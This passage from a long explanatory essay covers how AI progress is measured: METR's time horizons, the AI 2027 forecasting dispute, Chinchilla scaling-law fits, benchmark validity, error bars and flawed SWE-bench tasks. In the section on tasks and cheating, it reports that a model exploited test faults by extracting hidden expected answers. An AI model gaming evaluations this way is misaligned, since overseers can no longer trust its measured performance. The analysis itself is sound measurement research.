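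Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, stood by the long-run slope but listed further limits in a post for METR. He wrote that he did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He also warned that a horizon is not the time an AI can work alone, since AI usually finishes much faster than a person, and that some jobs are worth handing over only if the AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need about 300 varied, almost error-free tasks in each range of lengths.

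### A dispute about 80 per cent success

An outside analyst refitted METR's data with a Bayesian version of a model that examiners use for school tests. METR's curve depends only on how long a task takes people, whereas the analyst's model also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The analyst argued that an 80 per cent horizon could then mean either the length at which an AI model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on a typical task, or the length at which its average success rate across easy and hard tasks is 80 per cent. In a hypothetical example, an AI model might succeed 98 per cent of the time on an easy one-hour task, 80 per cent on a typical one and 20 per cent on a hard one. Its horizon would be one hour by the first meaning but shorter by the second, because its average across the three tasks is only 66 per cent.

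The analyst first claimed that METR's figure referred to the typical task and was therefore too optimistic. METR's staff replied that their curve uses results from every task, easy or hard, so it is closer to the average. The analyst accepted that the claim was wrong.

The two estimates still differed widely. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80 per cent horizon was 42 minutes, and the analyst's average version was about 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a separate Bayesian model, which gave recent models 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's own figures. He suggested that the analyst's model had treated guesses about human times as measurements, so errors in the guesses made tasks of the same length seem to differ more in difficulty. The distinction between typical and average tasks is purely statistical, but applying it required knowing how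 METR obtained the times, which the analyst had not looked into.

### Curves that agree about the past

The same reanalysis tried four shapes for the growth of AI ability over time: METR's straight line, two curves that bent upwards and one that levelled off. They fitted the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The levelling curve almost never reached month-long tasks, while the other three all eventually did. METR's staff objected that data going back to 2019 would favour some shapes over others, but the analyst added the older models and still found little difference in fit.

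This problem was central to a dispute over *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its authors built a model to forecast the arrival of a *superhuman coder*, an AI that could do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's 80 per cent horizons, sometimes with regular doublings and sometimes with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

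T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

This total stays below 10T for any n. With T at the authors' central estimate of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table starts both curves at 15 minutes and leaves out the model's separate allowance for AI speeding up research.

| Months from the start | Doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
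| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

After a year, the curves differ by about 20 per cent, far less than the usual uncertainty in METR's estimates (about a factor of two in each direction). After three years, one is about 155 times as high as the other. By the time the data can distinguish them, much of the period people wanted to forecast has passed.

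The best-known critic of the model was titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who claimed some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it. titotal pointed out that the date when the model's time horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so the date would be the same for an AI that could initially do only a nanosecond of human work. titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that recent research had been much slower than the model's authors believed. Anyone who could read the equations and the code could have made both objections.

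The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They blamed the poor fit to the past largely on a bug and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing the errors titotal identified pushed the median date for a superhuman coder back by nine months. After they also addressed points from another critic, Peter Johnson, and made a few improvements of their own, one forecaster's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of arrival by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

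The forecasters kept the accelerating curve and thought they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which regular doublings never reach. They also argued that moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks depends mostly on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, which an AI can reuse, whereas short tasks depend more on specialized knowledge. titotal doubted the first argument because an infinite horizon, taken literally, would mean completing tasks that would take a person infinite time. The forecasters had conceded in their original account of the model that the horizon might stay finite, since an AI better than people could still fail more often as tasks got longer. titotal thought the second argument might be backwards, since AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from.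 That objection depends on facts about AI that a physicist is no better placed to know than the forecasters are.

titotal advised people not to base important decisions on models with so little support. The forecasters replied that people can't avoid the question, because someone who decides to attend law school is already assuming something about how soon AI will do lawyers' work. They challenged critics to produce a better model. titotal had deliberately offered none. That left titotal's undercutting criticism intact, but it gave little help to someone choosing a career.

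### A scaling law with a faulty fit

Time horizons are a trend over calendar time. *Scaling laws* describe instead how a language model improves as developers make it larger or train it on more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the company DeepMind published the best-known one, named after their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of *tokens*, the words and fragments of words in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. Hoffmann's team estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28.

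The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so developers can use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann's team estimated the best division with this formula and two other methods. For Chinchilla's budget, the formula gave about 40 billion parameters, while the other methods gave close to 70 billion. The team built Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens.

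In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, which researches AI trends, tried to replicate the formula. The original data were not public, so they recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. The original formula fitted these results poorly. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The team refitted the formula and got 1.82 for E, 482 for A, 2,085 for B, 0.35 for α and 0.37 for β. With these values, the same budget gives about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to what DeepMind had built.

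The original researchers accepted the criticism. Their program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them. The averages were so small that the search for the best fit stopped too early. The correction also resolved the disagreement between the three methods. Besiroglu's team worked in the field, but someone who had never trained a language model could have noticed the poor fit or the impossible intervals.

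It did not establish that the formula holds beyond the sizes tested. In 2025, Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that 45 described the trend with a *power law*, a formula like Chinchilla's in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another. Most left out details needed to reproduce the fit. When Li and her colleagues changed such details in their own experiments, the conclusion could change too, including the recommended number of tokens per parameter.

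### Tasks, timings and cheating

Better curve fitting cannot show whether METR's tasks resemble real work. The tasks are mostly self-contained and scored automatically, while many real projects have vague goals and depend on other people. Kwa reported that horizons for tasks such as operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. All AI benchmarks share the wider problem of whether a test measures the skill it is meant to measure.

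In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares the trend with figures from inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from whose time is measured, since an expert in a particular area may finish up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR timed. Staff may also give an AI harder work as it improves, which would make its progress on real tasks look slower. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, so it partly reflects his judgement.

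Even by METR's own standards, its figures for how long the long tasks take are weak. In January 2026, only 5 of the 31 tasks that METR thought would take at least eight hours had measured human times, and researchers had estimated the rest. Kwa noted that METR's calculation of a task's length left out failed attempts, although a failure after ten hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. His colleague Tom Cunningham warned him that if researchers consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, METR could be misjudging how much growth accelerated in 2025.

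Cheating made the problem severe in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). The model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
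| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may understate what the model could do honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the estimates robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, partly because of the long-term trend in AI. That is a reasonable use of the trend, but it means the judgement is not independent evidence that the trend continued.

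### METR's position in November 2026

For *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its nearly exhausted set. Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

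The results were much worse on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who had catalogued data leakage in other sciences, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

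Earlier in November, METR had published a separate study of the company Anthropic. Rodriguez summarizes its main finding in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR found that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

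The task was again to tell two shapes of trend line apart. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by growth at the old rate. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models favours a line that has become steeper. Outsiders cannot fully check this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Statisticians can question a fit only if they can get the data, as Besiroglu's team did by recovering it from a chart.

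### How the sceptics' predictions fared

Some people rejected the trends without examining any particular fit, arguing that no exponential growth lasts forever. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning was hitting a wall and that scaling laws were only observations, which might stop holding. He was right that nothing guarantees them, but METR's time horizons have since grown from minutes to about a week, so progress has not stalled on the tasks METR measures. The general argument can't be used to work out when growth will slow, and an analyst who used it to predict an early slowdown would have been wrong for several years.

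More specific doubts did somewhat better. After GPT-5 appeared in August 2025 with an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which had the horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of the year. The commenter couldn't see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon by then, and none did. But by Naam's account of METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview reached 4 hours early in 2026, so the curve was only a few months too early for that horizon.

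People who expected progress to return to its long-run average rate also underestimated it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the predictions she had made for software a month earlier already looked much too cautious. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had a time horizon of about 40 hours.

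The forecasts based on different starting years can be checked in the same way. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have reached about 25 hours by September if it doubled every 196 days, or about 63 hours if it doubled every 89 days. A 40-hour working week falls between the two, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The horizon would pass 167 hours, a month of work, in spring 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, or that autumn if it doubled every 196 days. Kwa's post, written before the 2026 results, gave 2030.

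## Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to?

METR's time horizons come from one collection of tasks. Most other claims about AI progress rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a company reports that its model scored 85 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, readers tend to conclude that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. That conclusion depends on the benchmark's *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability or trait that people use it to measure.

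### An idea from personality testing

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. Lee Cronbach, a specialist in testing, and Paul Meehl, who had compared clinicians with formulas, served on a committee deciding what evidence psychologists should have before publishing a test. They then developed the idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

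In one of their examples, students' scores on a test have a correlation of .50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That is enough to use the test to predict sweaty palms. But a psychologist who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. It would help if high scorers seemed tense to their friends, and if scores had almost no relation to students' career aims.

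Researchers now distinguish several kinds of evidence for construct validity.

| Evidence | What researchers check | Example for a test of mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the questions cover the whole ability | A test with only school word problems leaves out proofs |
| Criterion | Whether scores predict a result that matters outside the test | Models with higher scores find more of the mistakes in engineers' calculations |
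| Convergent | Whether scores agree with other tests of the same ability | Models with higher scores also write proofs that mathematicians grade more highly |
| Discriminant | Whether scores agree less closely with tests of other abilities | The test ranks models differently from a test of general knowledge |

Each kind of evidence can mislead. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests meant to measure the same ability disagree, either test may be at fault, or there may be no single ability to measure. The criterion used to check a test may also be worse than the test itself. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched how hot things felt, but they now trust the readings more than their own sense of heat.

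### What researchers report about their benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine specialists in those fields reviewed the selected papers. About 78 per cent of the papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so about 59 per cent of the papers had a contested definition or none.

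Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, even though the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the reviewers did not always agree. When they assessed 46 of the papers twice, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

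Many researchers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Some benchmarks reuse problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems keep the arithmetic easy, so they don't test how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for language models. A statistician looking only at the scores would have no reason to suspect this gap.

### Do similar benchmarks agree?

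In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose scores depended on how the answers were formatted. They then ranked the models on each of the remaining 48 benchmarks and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. Their approach adapts one that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959 for psychological tests.

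Benchmarks for the same ability usually ranked the models in a similar order, but so did benchmarks for different abilities. A model's rank on one reasoning benchmark predicted its rank on a knowledge benchmark about as well as its rank on another reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure different abilities (discriminant validity), though it does not prove that they measure the same thing. Some models may be better at everything, and Desai's team did not adjust for general ability.

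Safety benchmarks with the same label often gave conflicting results. Many of the correlations among benchmarks for bias, and among those for refusing harmful requests, were close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not take this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated faults. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as researchers had expected when they built separate benchmarks for excessive refusal.

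Two benchmarks were more likely to agree if they used the same answer format than if they tested the same concept, especially when another language model graded the answers.

Desai's team also found that BBQ, a test of social bias, is probably mislabeled. Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias when they release a model. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that it's impossible to tell from the text. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. These correlations were easy to calculate, but Desai and colleagues had to read the questions to explain them.

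### Error bars

Even a valid benchmark contains a limited number of questions. Suppose that a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, and that the questions are independent random draws from a much larger pool. The *standard error*, which measures how far the score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool, is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

For a score of 85 per cent on 500 questions, this gives

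√(0.85 × 0.15 / 500) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so here it runs from about 82 to 88 per cent. Someone who had never seen the benchmark could calculate this, yet Bean's team found that only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The standard error formula understates uncertainty when several questions share a source text. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage give researchers less information than ten questions about ten passages. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller, who worked at Anthropic, showed others in his field how to correct for this with a method from the social sciences. On DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, he calculated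 a standard error of 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he accounted for shared passages.

Survey statisticians have a simple version of the correction. If each source supplies m questions, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source, they multiply the standard error by

√[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the 500 questions came from 50 passages with ten questions each, and ρ were 0.3, the standard error would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 points.

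Guang Qiu, a statistician at Florida State University, checked this rule on real results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026). One benchmark contained school mathematics problems, with many variants of each template. When Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from 100 different templates, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The effect was much smaller for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation only from 7.1 to 9.0 points. Qiu had to estimate ρ from the data, and it was about 0.74 for the templates and 0.04 for the software projects.

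Researchers can reduce the error in a comparison of two models by testing both on the same questions. In an invented example, model A scores 85 per cent and model B scores 82.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 395 | 30 |
| **A wrong** | 15 | 60 |

An analyst who knows only the two scores has to combine their standard errors, which gives 2.3 points for the difference. The confidence interval then runs from −1.6 to 7.6 points, so the models might be equally good. But the models had the same result on 455 of the 500 questions. An analyst who has the individual results can calculate the standard error from the difference on each question:

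√{[(30 + 15) / 500 − 0.03²] / 500} = 0.013, or 1.3 points

The interval is now 0.4 to 5.6 points, which suggests that A is better. The comparison is more precise because the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

All of this is familiar to statisticians. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automates such calculations with routines that are all decades old. But evaluation practice has been slow to change. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a 2026 study by Messing found that standard errors in typical evaluations were 40 to 60 per cent too small, which means the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

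Error bars also leave out bias in the choice of questions. Miller's formulas assume that researchers drew the questions at random, but only 17 per cent of the benchmarks in Bean's review used random sampling for even some of their questions. Adding more AIME problems would shrink the error bars without testing harder arithmetic, just as adding more volunteers would not have made the Santa Clara antibody survey representative.

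### When a benchmark is small

The usual confidence interval relies on the *central limit theorem* (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that this approximation is unsafe for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such benchmarks are becoming more common because expert questions are expensive to write.

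If a model gets 19 of a benchmark's 20 questions right, the usual 95 per cent interval for its accuracy runs from 85 to 105 per cent, although accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent. If it gets all 20 right, the standard error is zero, as though the model could never make a mistake. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally plausible runs from 84 to 99.9 per cent for the same perfect score. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that gives similar results.

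Bowyer's team tested the methods on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time. The main simulations favoured the Bayesian method, because the true accuracies came from the same distribution that the method assumes. When the team tried other distributions, the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the usual one.

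For a larger benchmark, the choice of interval hardly matters. With 85 per cent correct on 500 questions, the limits of the Wilson interval are within about 0.3 percentage points of the usual ones. Questions that share passages or templates can make a much bigger difference.

### Estimating difficulty and ability together

A plain percentage gives an easy question the same weight as a hard one. *Item response theory*, a set of methods from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The outside analyst who refitted METR's time horizons used a model of this kind. In the simplest version,

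chance of a correct answer = 1 / [1 + e^(b − a)]

where a is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. It is 88 per cent if ability exceeds difficulty by 2, and 12 per cent if it falls short by 2. A program searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

Researchers can also use the results to look for faulty questions. In the invented table below, the models run from weakest (1) to strongest (5).

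| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Wrong | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Q | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| R | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| S | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

Question P looks easy and question Q looks hard. Question R is unusual because only the weak models got it right. Its official answer may be wrong, or its wording may mislead a model that reads it carefully. With five models, the pattern could also be chance. Even with hundreds, someone who knows the subject would have to read the question to find the cause.

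S fits the theory well. The program will rate S as very difficult, but the results would look the same if the official answer were wrong or the question had no answer.

### Are models like human test-takers?

Tools from psychology and education rely on assumptions about people. Researchers developing a test for people can usually try it on a large sample of people who answer independently. Desai's 53 models came from only 31 families, and models in one family share much of their design and training. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Desai's team allowed for families in its confidence intervals, and warned that its item response model assumes each benchmark measures a single ability, which is probably untrue of some.

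Human abilities are also correlated in ways that a model's may not be. A person who can solve an AIME problem can almost certainly solve it with bigger numbers, given time and paper, so the easy arithmetic does little harm in a competition for people. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem would hardly affect a person's performance, but researchers have found that it can change a language model's score considerably.

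Ryan Kearns, one of Bean's co-authors, examined another difference in his master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). Psychologists use *factor models* to explain people's scores on many tests by a few underlying abilities. Kearns found that when researchers apply factor models to AI, the main "ability" is largely a stand-in for the number of parameters, which has no equivalent in people. Scaling laws take model size into account but not measurement error in the benchmarks.

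Kearns combined the two approaches in a model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores with some error. Once he allowed for complexity, it fitted results from a public leaderboard better than an ordinary factor model did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than scaling laws did. But companies often keep the size of their best models secret, which limits where others can use the method.

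These differences are a good reason to doubt that a factor or an estimated ability means the same thing for a model as for a person. They do not affect the standard error of a score, or the finding that BBQ accuracy agrees with the wrong set of benchmarks, because neither depends on a theory of the human mind.

### Reading the questions

In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a fault in real software and has to fix the code. It passes if its code passes hidden tests taken from the project's own repair. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. In 2026, OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that many flawed tasks had remained.

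OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or about 82 tasks. That percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had chosen tasks that gave a model trouble. But 82 tasks are 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500, and the best models were then failing about 19 per cent, so flawed tasks could account for much of what they still got wrong.

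In about a third of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair did not need. One test tried to load a function called *get_annotation*, which the task did not name, so a model that fixed the fault with a differently named function would fail. In nearly a fifth, the tests checked for something the task did not describe. One task described a single fault in a mathematics program, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three. To recognize such flaws, a reviewer has to understand the code well enough to think of other correct repairs. In a table of results, these tasks would look like question S.

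OpenAI also found *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. This form of data leakage was likely here because the software and its fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called *edit_only* that the task did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it. In an item response model, that success would count as evidence of high ability.

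To look for more cases of contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the task descriptions word for word. Because GPT-5 had been given the answers, another model checked the strongest cases to confirm that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that contamination occurred, but not how much it raised any model's score.

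OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. A process relying mainly on AI agents identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers, five per task, identified 249. Models were already passing 80.3 per cent of the tasks, so if the estimate is right, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete repairs, which would raise scores, while stricter tests lowered them.

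Some flaws are easier for an outsider to find. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline-booking tasks. Anyone can test an idle agent without knowing the subject, just as anyone can put a dead salmon in a scanner, but explaining why doing nothing counts as success takes some knowledge of the tasks.

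FrontierMath is much harder to check, because a reviewer needs to know the relevant branch of mathematics to establish that an answer is wrong. It contains about 300 difficult problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. In June 2026 Epoch released a revised version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Error bars did not indicate a fault on that scale, since the standard error of a score on 300 problems is at most 2.9 percentage points by the usual formula. The share of faulty problems does not show how wrong the scores were, because some corrections may not have changed whether a model's answer counted as right.

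Epoch keeps most of the problems private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outside mathematicians from checking them for errors. The secrecy works only if everyone with access cooperates. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation, and *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) says the company's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

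## Which criticisms of method need knowledge of the subject?

Anyone can calculate a benchmark's error bars, but it took experienced engineers to find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified. Both are criticisms of method, so a methodologist might claim the authority to make either of them. The argument for that claim has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whether data support a conclusion depends on the form of the inference, which is the pattern it shares with inferences about other subjects.
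2. Methodologists know which forms are sound.
3. Methodologists can therefore judge whether data support a conclusion in any field.

The first premise is true of *deduction*, where the conclusion has to be true if the premises are. Whole numbers always add up to a whole number, so the check for impossible averages works in any field. But scientists mostly rely on *induction*, where the conclusion goes beyond the data, as when a researcher generalizes from a few samples.

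### Bismuth and wax

Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that the first premise is false for induction. Suppose a chemist finds that a few samples of bismuth, a metal, melt at 271°C and concludes that all bismuth does. The chemist then finds that a few samples of wax melt at 91°C and concludes that all wax does. Both inferences have the same form:

Some A's are B's. Therefore, all A's are B's.

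Chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the one about bismuth, but the inference about wax is weak. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which may melt at different temperatures. Norton calls the fact that justifies an inductive inference its *material postulate*. He holds that every sound inductive inference has one, even if the scientist is unaware of it, and that these facts hold only within particular subjects.

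Restricting this form of inference to uniform A's does not remove the need for knowledge of the subject. Samples of bismuth can differ in shape and location, but they must be uniform in whatever determines the melting point, and only chemistry can identify that. Without the chemistry, "uniform" just means "of the kind for which this inference works".

Norton makes a similar point about the common advice to choose the simplest curve that fits the data. An analyst studying growth will try an exponential curve, and one studying a cycle will try a sine wave, because those curves appear in the laws of growth and cycles. Changing the scale of one variable can also turn a curve into a straight line, so no curve is simplest for every subject.

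A methodologist who knew no chemistry could not tell the good inference from the bad one, but could ask what fact supports each and whether anyone has checked it. Norton recommends these questions because a particular fact is easier to judge than the reliability of a general pattern of reasoning. The statisticians in the Clark case did much the same when they asked for evidence that cot deaths within a family are independent.

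### Can general rules be saved?

A defender of general rules can add the fact about elements as a premise: "samples of an element generally share their melting point, bismuth is an element, so other samples of bismuth probably melt at 271°C". The same form works for many subjects. Norton accepts that adding a fact can sometimes make an inference fully deductive, but replies that this only moves the risk of error to the earlier step of accepting the fact. On either view, an outside critic still has to rely on someone's knowledge of elements.

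Bayesians have a more ambitious reply. They use one theorem for every subject, and the facts enter as probabilities. Take Norton's example of the claim that all swans are white, and suppose that someone then sees a white swan. If the claim is true, any swan they see is certain to be white, so the theorem gives

new probability = p / [p + w(1 − p)]

where p is the probability of the claim beforehand and w is the chance of seeing a white swan if the claim is false. With p at 50 per cent, the new probability is 53 per cent if w is 0.9 and 91 per cent if w is 0.1. The theorem guarantees that a white swan can't count against the claim, but someone has to know about swans to say how strongly it counts in favour.

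Researchers can also create the fact that an inference needs. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups are unlikely to differ greatly in anything else. Norton counts random assignment as a material postulate too, but it is a fact about the study, not the disease. A statistician can check it by asking how the researchers assigned the patients. In the same way, a random sample supports an estimate for a whole population, whether of voters or trees.

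This is a good reply for the methodologist, and it helps explain why outsiders have more trouble with observational data. Nobody assigned people to smoke, and the Santa Clara volunteers chose to take part, so critics had to know something about smokers and volunteers. Randomization also doesn't show whether a drug that works in the trial's patients will work in older ones. Only someone with medical knowledge can judge whether the two groups will respond alike, as samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, or differently, as samples of wax do.

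The second premise also has a gap, because a methodologist who knows the sound forms still has to recognize which one a problem has. Ballantyne describes an experiment in which people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same structure. People can also see a familiar form where there isn't one. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One boy said he answered 36 because that is what you do in such problems. The cognitive scientists who seem to have counted each patient's two antibody results as two patients made a subtler mistake of this kind.

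### Undercutting and rebutting

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of reason for giving up a belief. Suppose a wall looks red. If the person who painted it says it is white, you have a *rebutting* reason, which suggests that the belief is false. If you learn that a red lamp is shining on the wall, you have an *undercutting* reason. The wall may still be red, but its appearance is no longer good evidence of its colour. A counter-estimate is usually a rebutting reason, because it and the original figure can't both be right.

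Undercutting usually takes less knowledge of the subject. In an invented example, a council puts speed cameras at the junctions that had the most accidents last year, and accidents there fall from 30 to 20. A statistician can object that junctions chosen after an unusually bad year would probably have improved anyway. The objection relies on the fact that accident numbers vary by chance from year to year, which most people know.

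The critic needs much more knowledge of the subject to estimate how many accidents the cameras prevented. If the junctions averaged 24 accidents a year over the previous decade, the cameras may have prevented four instead of ten. But that counter-estimate assumes that traffic, road layout and the reporting of accidents stayed the same. If an estimate needs five independent assumptions and each has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A critic can undercut an estimate by showing that one of its assumptions is unsupported, but has to defend every assumption behind a counter-estimate.

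A critic must do more than name something that could be wrong, and how much more depends on what the researchers have already shown. In the Clark case, pointing out an unsupported assumption was enough. The link between smoking and lung cancer was already well supported, so critics needed more than the possibility that a gene caused both smoking and cancer.

### Six objections to one study

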